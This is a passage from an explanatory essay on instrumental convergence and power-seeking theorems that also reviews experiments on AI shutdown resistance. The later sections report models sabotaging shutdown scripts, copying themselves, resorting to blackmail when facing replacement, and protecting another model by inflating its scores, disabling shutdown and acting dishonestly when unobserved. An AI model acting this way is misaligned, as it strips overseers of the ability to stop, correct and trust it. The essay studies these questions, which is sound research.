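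The agent might also be exploited. It might trade a short life with four diamonds for a long life with 30, since it has no preference between them, and then trade that for a short life with three diamonds, which is worse than what it started with. It can avoid this by remembering the options it has turned down and never accepting anything worse than one of them, but its choices then depend on its history.

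A deeper objection is that agents may gain by closing the gaps in their preferences. An agent might accept a change to its diamond collection only if the change reduces neither the collection's size nor its beauty. It would refuse a deal that adds ten units of size and removes one unit of beauty, and it would also refuse the reverse. By committing in advance to accept both deals, it would gain nine units of each. An agent that made many such commitments would act more and more as if it traded size for beauty at a fixed rate, and so like a maximiser.

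Gaps between short and long lives leave less room for deals of this kind. If the agent paid to make a long life more likely and then paid to make it less likely, the two changes would cancel out and the agent would have lost both payments. Thornley's proposal may therefore survive this objection, even if the objection defeats many other kinds of incomplete preference. The proposal still requires designers to create an agent that keeps the gap exactly where they put it.

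### Which limits remove the incentive?

The limits affect reasons to acquire resources differently from reasons to survive:

| Limit | Reason to acquire more resources | Reason to avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One diamond, with as much certainty as possible | Weaker, but with no clear end | Lasts until the agent is certain it has succeeded |
| Satisficing | Undetermined among acceptable plans | Undetermined, unless shutdown would make every plan unacceptable |
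| Quantilising | Present for ordinary means, and rarely acted on for extraordinary ones | Depends on how common resistance is in the base distribution |
| One diamond, with a penalty on side effects | None beyond what the task needs, if the measure is sound | Lasts until the task is done, unless resistance costs more than it gains |
| Short horizon | Present only for means that pay off in time | Lasts until the deadline |
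| Vague project | Enough for an acceptable result, with more optional | Lasts until the result is acceptable |
| No preference between short and long lives | Unchanged | None that is worth paying for |

Only the penalty and the gap between short and long lives can remove an incentive completely, and each removes a different one. The penalty works only if the target is also limited, and the gap works only if the agent keeps its preferences incomplete. A designer could combine them by asking for one diamond by the end of the month, with a penalty for side effects and no preference about how long the agent runs. This agent would buy its three furnaces and would not give up even one of them to stop its owners from switching it off.

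## What do proofs about most goals say about one particular goal?

Whether the one-diamond agent buys a fourth furnace depends on what the furnace costs. Several researchers have looked for results that don't depend on such details. They describe an agent's choices mathematically, leave its goal unspecified, and prove what it would do under most goals, or under every goal that meets certain conditions. A choice between four outcomes shows the basic idea.

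### One outcome or three

Suppose an agent has to enter one of two branches. The smaller branch leads to outcome a, and the larger one lets the agent choose between b, c and d. We don't know the agent's goal, so we give each outcome a random utility between 0 and 1, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one is in the larger branch three times in four. When it is, an agent that maximises utility will enter that branch, even if it doesn't value choice for its own sake.

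The result is different if the goal is coarser and each outcome is simply acceptable or unacceptable, with even odds. The larger branch is then better if a is unacceptable and at least one of the other three outcomes is acceptable, which has a probability of 1/2 × (1 − 1/8), or 43.75%. The smaller branch is better if only a is acceptable, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/8, or 6.25%. In the remaining 50% of cases, the branches tie.

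If each outcome has a chance p of being acceptable, the larger branch is strictly better with probability (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)³), and the smaller one with probability p(1 − p)³:

| Chance that an outcome is acceptable | Larger branch better | Smaller branch better | Tie, both acceptable | Tie, neither acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.4% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 43.75% | 6.25% | 43.75% | 6.25% |
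| 90% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.01% |

As the standard gets easier, the agent can more often meet it in either branch. At 90%, nearly nine goals in ten give it no reason to prefer the extra options. (A very strict standard also produces many ties, because neither branch contains anything acceptable.) When the branches differ, the agent nearly always prefers the larger one. An easy goal therefore often gives an agent no reason to seek options, though it seldom gives a reason to avoid them.

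Ties matter when entering the larger branch carries a penalty, even one too small to affect the choice unless the branches are otherwise equal. An agent with finely graded utilities still enters the larger branch almost three times in four. If the agent only distinguishes acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, and each outcome is equally likely to be either, the penalty breaks every tie in favour of the smaller branch, and the agent enters the larger one only 43.75% of the time. If each outcome has a 90% chance of being acceptable, that falls to about 10%.

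However, a vague standard isn't always coarse. If an agent thinks that a has a 70% chance of counting as acceptable and b an 80% chance, it prefers b, even though its goal can only be met or not met. Its expected utilities are probabilities of success, which seldom tie exactly. So if each outcome is equally likely to have the highest probability, the agent again prefers the larger branch three times in four. An easy goal produces a tie only when the agent is equally sure of success in both branches.

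### What "most goals" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this kind for much more complicated choices. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, after any discount for later rewards.

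Turner and colleagues take any reward function and rearrange which state gets which reward. All the rearrangements form an orbit. In their sense, one option beats another for "most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements strictly favour it as strictly favour the other. They don't need to assume that some goals are more probable than others.

With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four outcomes, there are 24 rearrangements, and 18 of them put the 4 in the larger branch. With three rewards of 1 and one of 0, there are only four. If outcome a gets the 0, the larger branch is strictly better. If b, c or d gets it, the branches tie, because each still contains a reward of 1. The larger branch is therefore better in one rearrangement and worse in none. "Most" here doesn't mean a majority of all goals, so this orbit supports a claim about "most" goals even though the branches tie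 for three quarters of its goals.

One of their theorems compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If one part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other, with only the states renamed, most goals favour the action that leads to the part containing the copy. This holds at any discount rate, as long as the agent can't reach either part any other way. Another theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, where the route they take doesn't matter. Given two similar sets of states they could stay in or cycles they could repeat, such agents tend to end up in the larger set.

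An agent that is switched off can only stay off, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player caught by a ghost stays on one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of lasting patterns of play. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward an agent could earn from there over a range of goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3. They give an environment where gaining power is a detour for most goals, because a few goals that benefit a lot from a state can raise its average. They prove nothing about energy or matter, and only conjecture that agents who care about the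 distant future will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It calls a decision-maker retargetable if changing one of its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, a decision-maker whose setting is a number from 1 to 6 might choose A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. A decision-maker that chooses A at every setting is not retargetable. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes this work as a chapter, extends the argument to random choices and to policies that agents learn in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

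A satisficer can show the same tendency. If it picks at random from the acceptable outcomes in the two branches, it will end up in the larger one three times in four, however easy its standard is. If it picks at random between acceptable branches, the figure is about 69% at even odds and 55% with the 90% standard. In both cases, a tie gives it no reason to give anything up to enter the larger branch. A tendency to end up with more options is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a willingness to give something up for them.

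### When more power helps every goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how strongly agents that maximise expected utility tend to pursue power. His agents move through a decision tree, a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability for every outcome, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. The agent's utility function comes from a random process that favours no outcome over another, leaves every range of utilities possible and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

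Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent, choosing between two positions, is at least as likely to choose the more powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to do so, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. The strength depends on how the lotteries in the two positions compare:

| What the more powerful position offers | Strength of convergence |
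|---|---|
| Every lottery in the other position, and some new ones | Strict |
| Every lottery in the other position, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
| A copy of the other position's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and some new ones | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve on each lottery in every direction | Strict |

Extra lotteries don't always make a position more attractive. Suppose one position gives outcomes x, y and z probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and a second lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second position offers the first position's lottery with x and y swapped, plus one more lottery. But an agent that prefers x to y will choose the first position, and an agent that prefers y to x will choose the second. The extra lottery attracts only agents that would have chosen the second position without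 it, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either position.

Absolute convergence, by contrast, doesn't depend on how the random process weighs one goal against another. If an agent can move a little probability from any outcome to any other, it can make a better outcome more likely, whatever it considers better. This works for every goal that isn't indifferent between all outcomes, including diamond, novelty and goals for which every outcome is either a success or a failure. But the condition is very demanding. It fails if the agent can already make some outcome certain, because that outcome can't become more probable. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may come close to helping with any goal, but admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

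Survival has a simpler connection with power. If an agent can get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing as by dying, survival keeps that lottery available and usually adds others. Free information has a similar advantage, since the agent can ignore it and act as it would have without it.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can give any outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The better position depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

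| Goal | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The term "power-seeking" hides the difference between two aims. An agent that is easy to satisfy mostly wants protection from its few bad outcomes, while one that is hard to satisfy wants the means to reach its few good outcomes. "Make one diamond" is easier to satisfy than "make as much diamond as possible", so it may give an agent reason to guard a furnace but not to look for another planet.

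The ranking problem disappears if an agent can gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Apart from what it gives up to gain that power, no maximiser can do better. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power than that of an agent with many powerful rivals, for which seeking power is risky and may rule out things it wants.

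### Resources that pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates resources to regions and acts in them, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent gives each region's final state a utility, adds these up, and follows a strategy with the highest possible total.

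Their theorems concern regions with a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns all the resources put into it, plus extra. For example, a solar panel eventually collects more energy than its manufacture took. Suppose an agent can achieve at most 100 units of utility outside a forest without using the forest's resources, and 130 units with the forest's energy. If the agent doesn't care what happens to the forest, all of its best strategies take resources from the forest. The same holds if the forest's condition can affect the agent's utility by at most 20 units, because 130 is more than 120. If the forest's condition can affect it by 40 units, the theorem doesn't show whether the best strategies take resources from the forest.

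Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently burned. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a bit and spends a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may give some regions more weight than others. If it gives one region no weight and has enough 0s to change elsewhere, it burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it turns the 0s there into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0.

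Plentiful energy elsewhere gives this agent, like the curious AI, no reason to leave Earth alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that each square metre of Earth's land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent would trade with people only while trade brought it more than taking things by force.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that it is unsurprising that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. In the toy universe, designers could give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then bring resources into it. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the theorems show disaster is likely. But a high weight protects people only if the agent's idea of a good region resembles theirs. If the agent gives the human region a high weight but wants it full of 1s, it will still rebuild it.

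These theorems apply to any goal that meets their conditions, so they are easier to test against a particular goal than a result about most goals is. Their main weakness is that the conditions include much of what a sceptic would question. The agent has to be a maximiser that knows how to exploit the region, and the resources have to be worth more to it than anything it would spoil by taking them.

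### Do random goals favour gathering resources?

Gallow is more sceptical. He gives each possible world a random utility, independent of the others. These utilities all have the same average, and each is as likely to fall above it as below it. In any single choice between two actions, an agent with utilities drawn this way is equally likely to prefer either one, even if only one of them gathers resources.

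With three or more actions, random agents slightly prefer actions that leave less to chance. The utility of a gamble is an average, and averages tend to be less extreme than single values. If the utility of a guaranteed outcome has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, the utility of an even gamble between two such outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The guaranteed outcome is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow sees no reason why gathering resources or improving one's intelligence should leave less to chance, and thinks that improving one's intelligence may leave more.

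Gallow does find that, in a series of choices, a random agent is biased towards having more choices later. An agent that can take today's prize or wait for one of many others will probably wait. But this isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so the random agent will often play.

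One complaint about this argument is that no action in his single choices resembles gathering resources. Each action has its own fixed odds of producing various results, and none gives the agent a better way to reach results that another action might also produce. Suppose instead that a machine makes a diamond or a sapphire with even odds, and a free control lets the agent choose which. An agent that cares only about the gem will use the control unless it values both gems equally.

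Gallow would reply that an agent may also care about how it gets the diamond. A diamond made with the control and a diamond made without it are then different outcomes, in what he calls a "grand world" decision. If the four outcomes have independent utilities, each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the better of the two controlled outcomes beats the average of the other two 17 times in 24 (about 71%). The tendency is weaker but still there, and Gallow's two biases explain it, because the control adds a choice and removes some chance. So the complaint is right that more control favours an agent even on his assumptions. But acquiring real resources often has a downside. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent that wants only to deliver milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources it doesn't need.

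Gallow also objects that some definitions of power, such as the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that some of his own proofs are elementary, but argues that they have a practical consequence. If a position has room for improvement in every direction, an agent with almost any goal will accept at least a small risk to reach it, though the size of that risk depends on the goal.

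### Counting sheep

The theorems of Turner and colleagues depend on how a model divides the future into states. Thorstad shows this with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that replaces the single state of being switched off. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour going there. In the branching example, dividing outcome a into six outcomes with independent utilities raises its branch's chance of containing the best outcome from 1/4 to 6/9.

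Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad options. If they reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, they are no longer neutral about its goal. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. But a diamond maximiser would find no diamond in Dreamland, so it would stay out however many states there were. Showing that most rearrangements of a goal favour Dreamland doesn't help someone who has to contain an agent with that goal.

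An agent that counts new states might enter if it treated a million ways of counting sheep as separate states, but it would have little reason to enter if it treated them all as one. The theorem doesn't determine how the agent groups them.

Thorstad gives a moral version of the same problem. An agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the correct moral values among these options would rank another option above helping her, but this gives no reason to expect a moral agent to attack her.

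He also distinguishes pursuing some power from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A theorem about avoiding shutdown or keeping options open doesn't show that an agent lacks such concerns. Defenders can answer that a tendency to seek power is worth knowing about even if it falls short of catastrophe, since designers may have to remove it. Tarsney makes only this limited claim and leaves open how hard the tendency would be to remove.

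### Checking diamond and novelty directly

A proof that most goals favour an action doesn't show that a particular goal does. Suppose the smaller branch leads to a carbon-rich asteroid with nothing left to discover, and the larger one to a choice of three moons with little carbon but unfamiliar life. Without knowing the agent's goal, we might give the larger branch a 75% chance of being chosen. But we can predict that an agent maximising diamond will choose the asteroid, and that one maximising information gain will choose a moon.

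Maximising diamond fits the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares fairly well, because diamond in one region adds to diamond in another. However, their agent scores only the final state, whereas Yudkowsky's formula also counts how long the diamond lasts. A diamond maximiser isn't indifferent to a forest, since the forest's carbon could become diamond. Like the agent that gives some weight to every region of bits, it would convert what it could and use the rest for energy, if it gained more than it used up. We can conclude this without counting other goals.

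The theorems don't apply directly to an agent that maximises novelty, because its total utility isn't the sum of the utilities of separate regions. Once it has studied one moon, a second identical moon adds little novelty, though energy from the second moon may still help it explore something else.

The theorem about average reward is even less informative. In a world with a finite number of states, an agent that gets one point for each new state can earn only a finite total. Its average reward over unlimited time is therefore zero under every policy, so if it maximises this average, it has no reason to avoid shutdown. If it maximises the total, it has a reason to stay on for as long as it can reach new states. A diamond maximiser that is rewarded at every step for the amount of diamond then in existence can raise its average by creating a larger permanent stock.

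An agent that scores surprise can reject the control that helps most agents with random goals, because choosing the gem itself would remove the surprise. An agent that scores information gain is indifferent to that control once it knows that the machine is random. Both goals are called novelty, and a prediction about random goals doesn't show which of the two an agent has.

### Which goals would people give an agent?

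A claim about most goals can guide expectations about an unknown goal only if the goals in the calculation resemble those the agent might have. Suppose ten possible states contain from zero to nine tonnes of diamond. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different utilities to these states, and only one always ranks more diamond above less. Nearly all the others follow no simple pattern, and might rank three tonnes above seven and seven above four. People seldom ask for anything like that. Arbital's rough definition, which counts goals that short programs can express, gives simple patterns much more weight.

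Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Thorstad goes further, arguing that we should consider what designers will do, not what would happen if they used no judgement. Tarsney also says that he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random. Tarsney's symmetry condition describes someone who knows nothing about a goal, and that person should change their predictions after learning who set it.

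The correction could go in either direction. Many everyday requests are easy to satisfy and would produce ties. But a company might ask an agent to earn as much money as possible, which gives the agent more reason to gather resources than a random goal would. Suppose that, in the branching example, 60% of the goals people give would accept any of the four outcomes, 30% rank them at random without ties, and 10% ask for outcome a. The larger branch is then strictly better for 22.5% of goals and the smaller one for 17.5%. If entering the larger branch also carries a tiny penalty, the smaller one is better for 77.5% of goals. But if 90% of goals rank the outcomes at random without ties and the other 10% ask for a, the larger branch is better for 67.5%, and a tiny penalty changes almost nothing. These shares are invented, and the real ones can't be derived from a theorem because they depend on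 what people ask for and on what their systems learn to pursue.

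## Does the argument apply to AI systems whose goals are learned and loosely stated?

Nobody writes a utility function for a language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers first train it to imitate human writing, then reward it for succeeding at difficult tasks, a method called reinforcement learning. Finally, a user types an instruction such as "find me some cheap diamonds". The model's goals depend on all of these influences, and none of them gives it a complete ranking of outcomes.

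Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that such training produces goals at several levels. The system would "want" to succeed at its present task, to do the sorts of things that helped it succeed before, and to gain capabilities that make it more successful in general. If so, the wording of an instruction is a poor guide to how many resources a system will seek. For example, a system asked for one diamond may not stop there if it has learned to value capabilities for their own sake.

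When a trained system resists shutdown, its behaviour alone doesn't reveal the cause. At least four causes are possible, and more than one can be at work in the same system:

| Possible cause | Why the system resists shutdown | What should change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Useful means | It can't finish its task once it is off | Letting it finish first |
| Imitation | Machines in stories resist shutdown | Making the situation less like those stories |
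| Reward in training | Getting round interruptions earned it rewards | Rewarding something else |
| Misread instruction | It takes the shutdown notice for part of the task | Stating plainly what takes priority |

Only the first is instrumental convergence in the usual sense, but it can lead to the third. If getting round interruptions helps with most tasks, training on many tasks will tend to reward that behaviour.

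### Training an agent to value diamonds

Alex Turner, whose theorems about rearranged rewards concern agents with unknown goals, has also described how designers might give an agent a known one. Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, tells an invented but detailed story about a robot that learns to value diamonds:

1. The designers start with a network that has already learned about the world from a large body of data, and that has a concept of diamond much like ours.

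2. They reward the robot for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects that aren't diamonds. The robot's concept of diamond is the simplest thing that separates the good cases from the bad ones, so training should tie its decisions to that concept.

3. They set harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, and put a diamond at the end of each.

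4. They offer it gambles. It gets a penalty for choosing two diamonds for certain, and a reward for choosing an even chance of five. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so this pushes the robot towards wanting more diamonds instead of settling for a few.

5. The robot eventually understands its own training. It expects that a change in its values would lead to fewer diamonds, so it acts to prevent one.

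At the end of the story, the agent kills everyone, takes over the world and makes many diamonds. Turner counts this as a success because the exercise is only about whether designers can get a system to value something they have chosen.

The designers of Turner's robot never define diamond. The robot responds more strongly to things that fit its concept of diamond more clearly, so it steers towards typical diamonds and does not need to decide how pure a stone must be. Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser needed an exact formula because its designers had to write the goal down. A learned goal can be vague about borderline cases and still have a clear direction, which is the condition under which a vague goal favours gathering resources.

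Turner's agent, however, makes a lot of diamonds without being a maximiser. It also has weaker values, including winning games, pleasing people and gaining power. Turner thinks that training an agent to optimise a single quantity would be extremely hard and unnatural. Seeking power helps with many of the training tasks, so Turner expects training to strengthen that value until the agent seeks power for its own sake. Power would then have changed from an instrumental goal to a final one. This would make the agent harder to predict from its main goal, since it might keep gaining influence that brought it no more diamonds. The agent itself has to guard against this change in its values, because a growing desire for power could displace its interest in diamonds.

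Nate Soares, who had written about training a system to produce diamond, doubted the plan for three reasons. First, training only on diamonds would produce a robot that walks towards them but never learns to think, while adding tasks that require thought would also strengthen internal goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Second, the agent may learn near misses, such as a liking for glittering things, stones with a certain cut, or being close to a diamond. Third, when the agent reflects on its conflicting values, nothing guarantees that it will favour the diamond value. Similarly, people who enjoy mocking their opponents but feel slightly uneasy about it may decide, on reflection, that the unease was right, even though the enjoyment was stronger.

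Turner answered that an agent which mainly chooses by how many diamonds will result won't adopt new values that produce none. This is the usual argument for goal preservation, and it works only if the diamond value is already dominant when the agent starts to reflect. In Turner's story, the value is dominant by then because the agent learns about diamonds before anything more sophisticated. A commenter under the article was unsure that early lessons last. Each training step changes a very large network only slightly, so the order of the lessons may matter less than in a small one. Turner also lists unsolved problems, including a version of the ontological crisis. An agent that thinks it is a robot may discover that it is software running on many servers, and it is unclear what "being near a diamond" would then mean to it.

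They disagree mainly about whether there will be diamonds at the end, and much less about whether the agent will seek resources. Soares expects a failed version of the plan to fill the universe with something that isn't quite diamond, which would take as much matter and energy as diamond would. Some slightly wrong goals would need fewer resources. An agent that only wanted to be near a diamond could sit beside one stone, but like the agent that wants to keep a button pressed, it would still have a reason to protect itself and the stone for as long as it could.

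### Can competing drives restrain each other?

Turner's story uses shard theory, which describes a mind as a collection of "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. Someone may want pretzels when walking past a bag of them and not think about pretzels for the rest of the day. In an interview with Quintin Pope, who also works on the theory, Filan (2023) asks whether superhuman AI will look like ruthless, coherent optimisation or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". If it is a mishmash, the simplest premise of the argument for instrumental convergence fails, because the agent would have no single ranking that favours converting everything it can reach.

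A drive that conflicts with taking resources can restrain an agent, but how much depends on the drive's strength. Suppose an agent gives diamonds a weight of 0.9 and human approval a weight of 0.1. Seizing a mine would gain it 10 units of diamond and lose it 50 units of approval. The agent seizes the mine, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If it would lose 100 units of approval, the total would be −1 and it would not seize the mine. If nobody would find out, the approval drive might not restrain it at all.

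Drives that depend on the situation can be weaker still. In Turner's story, the wish for approval is active mainly around people like those the agent met in training, while the interests in diamonds and power are active almost everywhere. An agent planning a mine on an empty moon would be influenced by the drives that favour mining, but not by the one that might favour asking permission. But if concern for people were active in every situation and the desire for diamonds only in a workshop, the agent would be far less dangerous. We can't tell from shard theory alone which of these a training process will produce.

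The drives may also merge. Suppose Turner's agent stops to look at a nearby diamond and so misses a brief chance to obtain 100 others. Taking the 100 first and looking at the nearby one afterwards would have served both its drive to acquire diamonds and its drive to see them. An agent that notices such losses has a reason to replace its separate drives with one consistent policy, much as an agent with gaps in its preferences may gain by closing them. When a commenter asked whether such agents eventually become expected utility maximisers, Turner agreed that many would, but considered this a mild claim. The agent would have built its utility function from its own drives, and the function could include people's welfare as well as diamonds.

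Having many drives therefore makes the result less certain without making it safe. The drives may favour different uses for a hectare of land, but electricity and continued operation will help satisfy most of them, so the system can pursue both before it resolves any other conflict between its drives.

### An instruction to finish and an instruction to stop

In 2025, He and colleagues tested language models on tasks inspired by the paperclip maximiser. They reported that a model told to make money sometimes tried to copy itself without being asked. "Make money" sets no amount, so if it means "make as much as possible", having copies could help. But human writing often describes programs that copy themselves and escape, so the model could also have been imitating that writing.

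Palisade Research ran a test with a clearer conflict. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Palisade then made its instructions progressively firmer. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes one version that asked the model to allow shutdown even if its task was incomplete, another that said it must, and a firmest version that added that this took priority over any other instruction. Firmer wording mostly reduced the resistance but didn't end it. Grok 4 resisted more often under stricter wording, in 97% of trials instead of 93%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

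Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what the user wanted. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials of each version. The researchers counted the model as complying only if its very next action was to request the next problem and so trigger the shutdown:

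| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (the shutdown notice came as a surprise) | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but comply if a shutdown notice appears | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown matters more than the problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Solve the problems, then shut down | 100% |

Resistance was less common than the 7% pass rate suggests, because the strict rule counted any delay as a failure. Many of the 93% of trials that failed involved mild actions, such as handing in answers early or saving results. Still, in some trials where the model had received a warning, it tried to disable the shutdown program.

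The researchers also read the reasoning that the model wrote before acting. In the version with an advance warning, every time the model failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its main task or save its progress. In 89% of those failures, it had also considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Gemini itself classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample. A sceptic commenting on the article compared the test to a maths quiz in which the examiner says in advance that someone may take your pen and that you should let them, so hiding the pen would be strange. One of the researchers thought the test was more like an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game early may assume that the puzzle is to get the key without ending it.

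These results suggest that the model had no strong desire to survive for its own sake. If it had, it should have resisted when the researchers said they would replace it, or when they shut it down after it had finished. The model had no failures in 1,000 trials, so its true failure rate on these prompts is probably at most about 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions, in 500 trials each.

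The test is directly relevant to vague goals because the original instructions could reasonably be read in two ways. The model could either solve the problems unless someone shut it down, or solve them and treat the shutdown as an obstacle. Survival is useful only under the second reading. Leaving the priority unclear therefore didn't prevent instrumental reasoning, because it allowed the second reading, which a model with a long history of rewards for finishing tasks may favour.

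Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the resistance, though, because Palisade's firmest instruction also stated a clear priority and some models still resisted. DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own test, and it worked less well than theirs. One reason may be that their version also included instructions on how to comply. They had noticed that the model sometimes did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete their task, and the rate differed a lot between models and wordings.

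### Do long tasks require dangerous goals?

In the discussion under DeepMind's article, one critic accepted the numbers but thought they were beside the point. The critic argued that a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish its maths problems is behaving as the argument for instrumental convergence predicts. Clear instructions stop it only because, for now, it gives them more weight than that reasoning. The critic also expected the reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. A system that never pursued useful subgoals would do badly at almost any long project, so developers will keep selecting systems that do.

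Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of going wrong. A system that gives up at the first obstacle will finish about 37% of the time (0.99^100), while one that overcomes half of the obstacles will finish about 61% of the time (0.995^100). Training that rewards finished tasks will therefore favour persistence. It may not teach the system the difference between a broken tool, which is an obstacle to overcome, and an owner with an off-switch, who is not.

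One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the maths test showed only narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model keeps running because its particular task requires it. General instrumental convergence would mean that training had left the model with a tendency to preserve itself in any situation. The researcher worried much more about models with long-term, unbounded goals of their own than about models that pursue whatever goal their instructions contain. If people can set a goal for each session and add rules that override it, such as "never prevent us from turning you off", the model is a powerful and dangerous tool but not a dangerous agent in its own right.

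The critic did not find this very reassuring, because a system could receive a new goal every morning, work out each time that power would help achieve it, and seek power, without having any lasting goal.

Both are partly right. A long task doesn't need an unbounded goal. Building a bridge, for example, takes thousands of steps but ends when the bridge opens. The critic's argument is therefore a good reason to expect narrow instrumental behaviour from capable systems, but a weaker reason to expect them to seek unlimited power.

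The researcher's remedy works only if models obey overriding rules, and Palisade's later experiments give some reason to doubt that they will. Developers usually put standing rules in a "system prompt", text that the model receives before the user's message. Palisade found that models were consistently less likely to allow shutdown when the instruction to do so was in the system prompt than in the user's message. The critic also pointed out that a rule about shutdown covers only shutdown. The rule in DeepMind's test wouldn't stop a model from reporting its user to the government, for example, and nobody can list in advance every unwelcome action that might help a model reach its goal.

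### Protecting another model

Other experiments are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. The AI company Anthropic placed models in fictional situations in which they were about to be replaced. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, some models resorted to blackmail even when they faced only replacement and no conflict over their task, and explicit safety warnings in their instructions didn't reliably prevent it. But later research by Google DeepMind, described by Kahn (2026) in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, traced much of this sort of behaviour to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without that emphasis, which companies hardly ever use in practice, the risk of scheming or sabotage fell almost to nothing.

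Kahn mainly describes an experiment in which researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz asked seven models to assess another AI model or manage its files. Documents available to the models showed that doing the job honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told them to prevent this, and the instructions didn't stress any goal. All seven protected the other model at significant rates, for instance by inflating its scores. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good working history with the other model. Some models behaved dishonestly only when they thought nobody was watching.

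Saving the other model did not help with the task, which was to assess that model accurately. The assessing model did the task worse in order to keep the other one running. A misread instruction is also an unlikely cause, since the instructions did not mention survival. The researchers suggest that the cause could be role-play, patterns in the training text, an idea of harm that safety training had stretched too far, or a real motive to preserve models. Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour fits the explanation about harm well. It openly refused to take part, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

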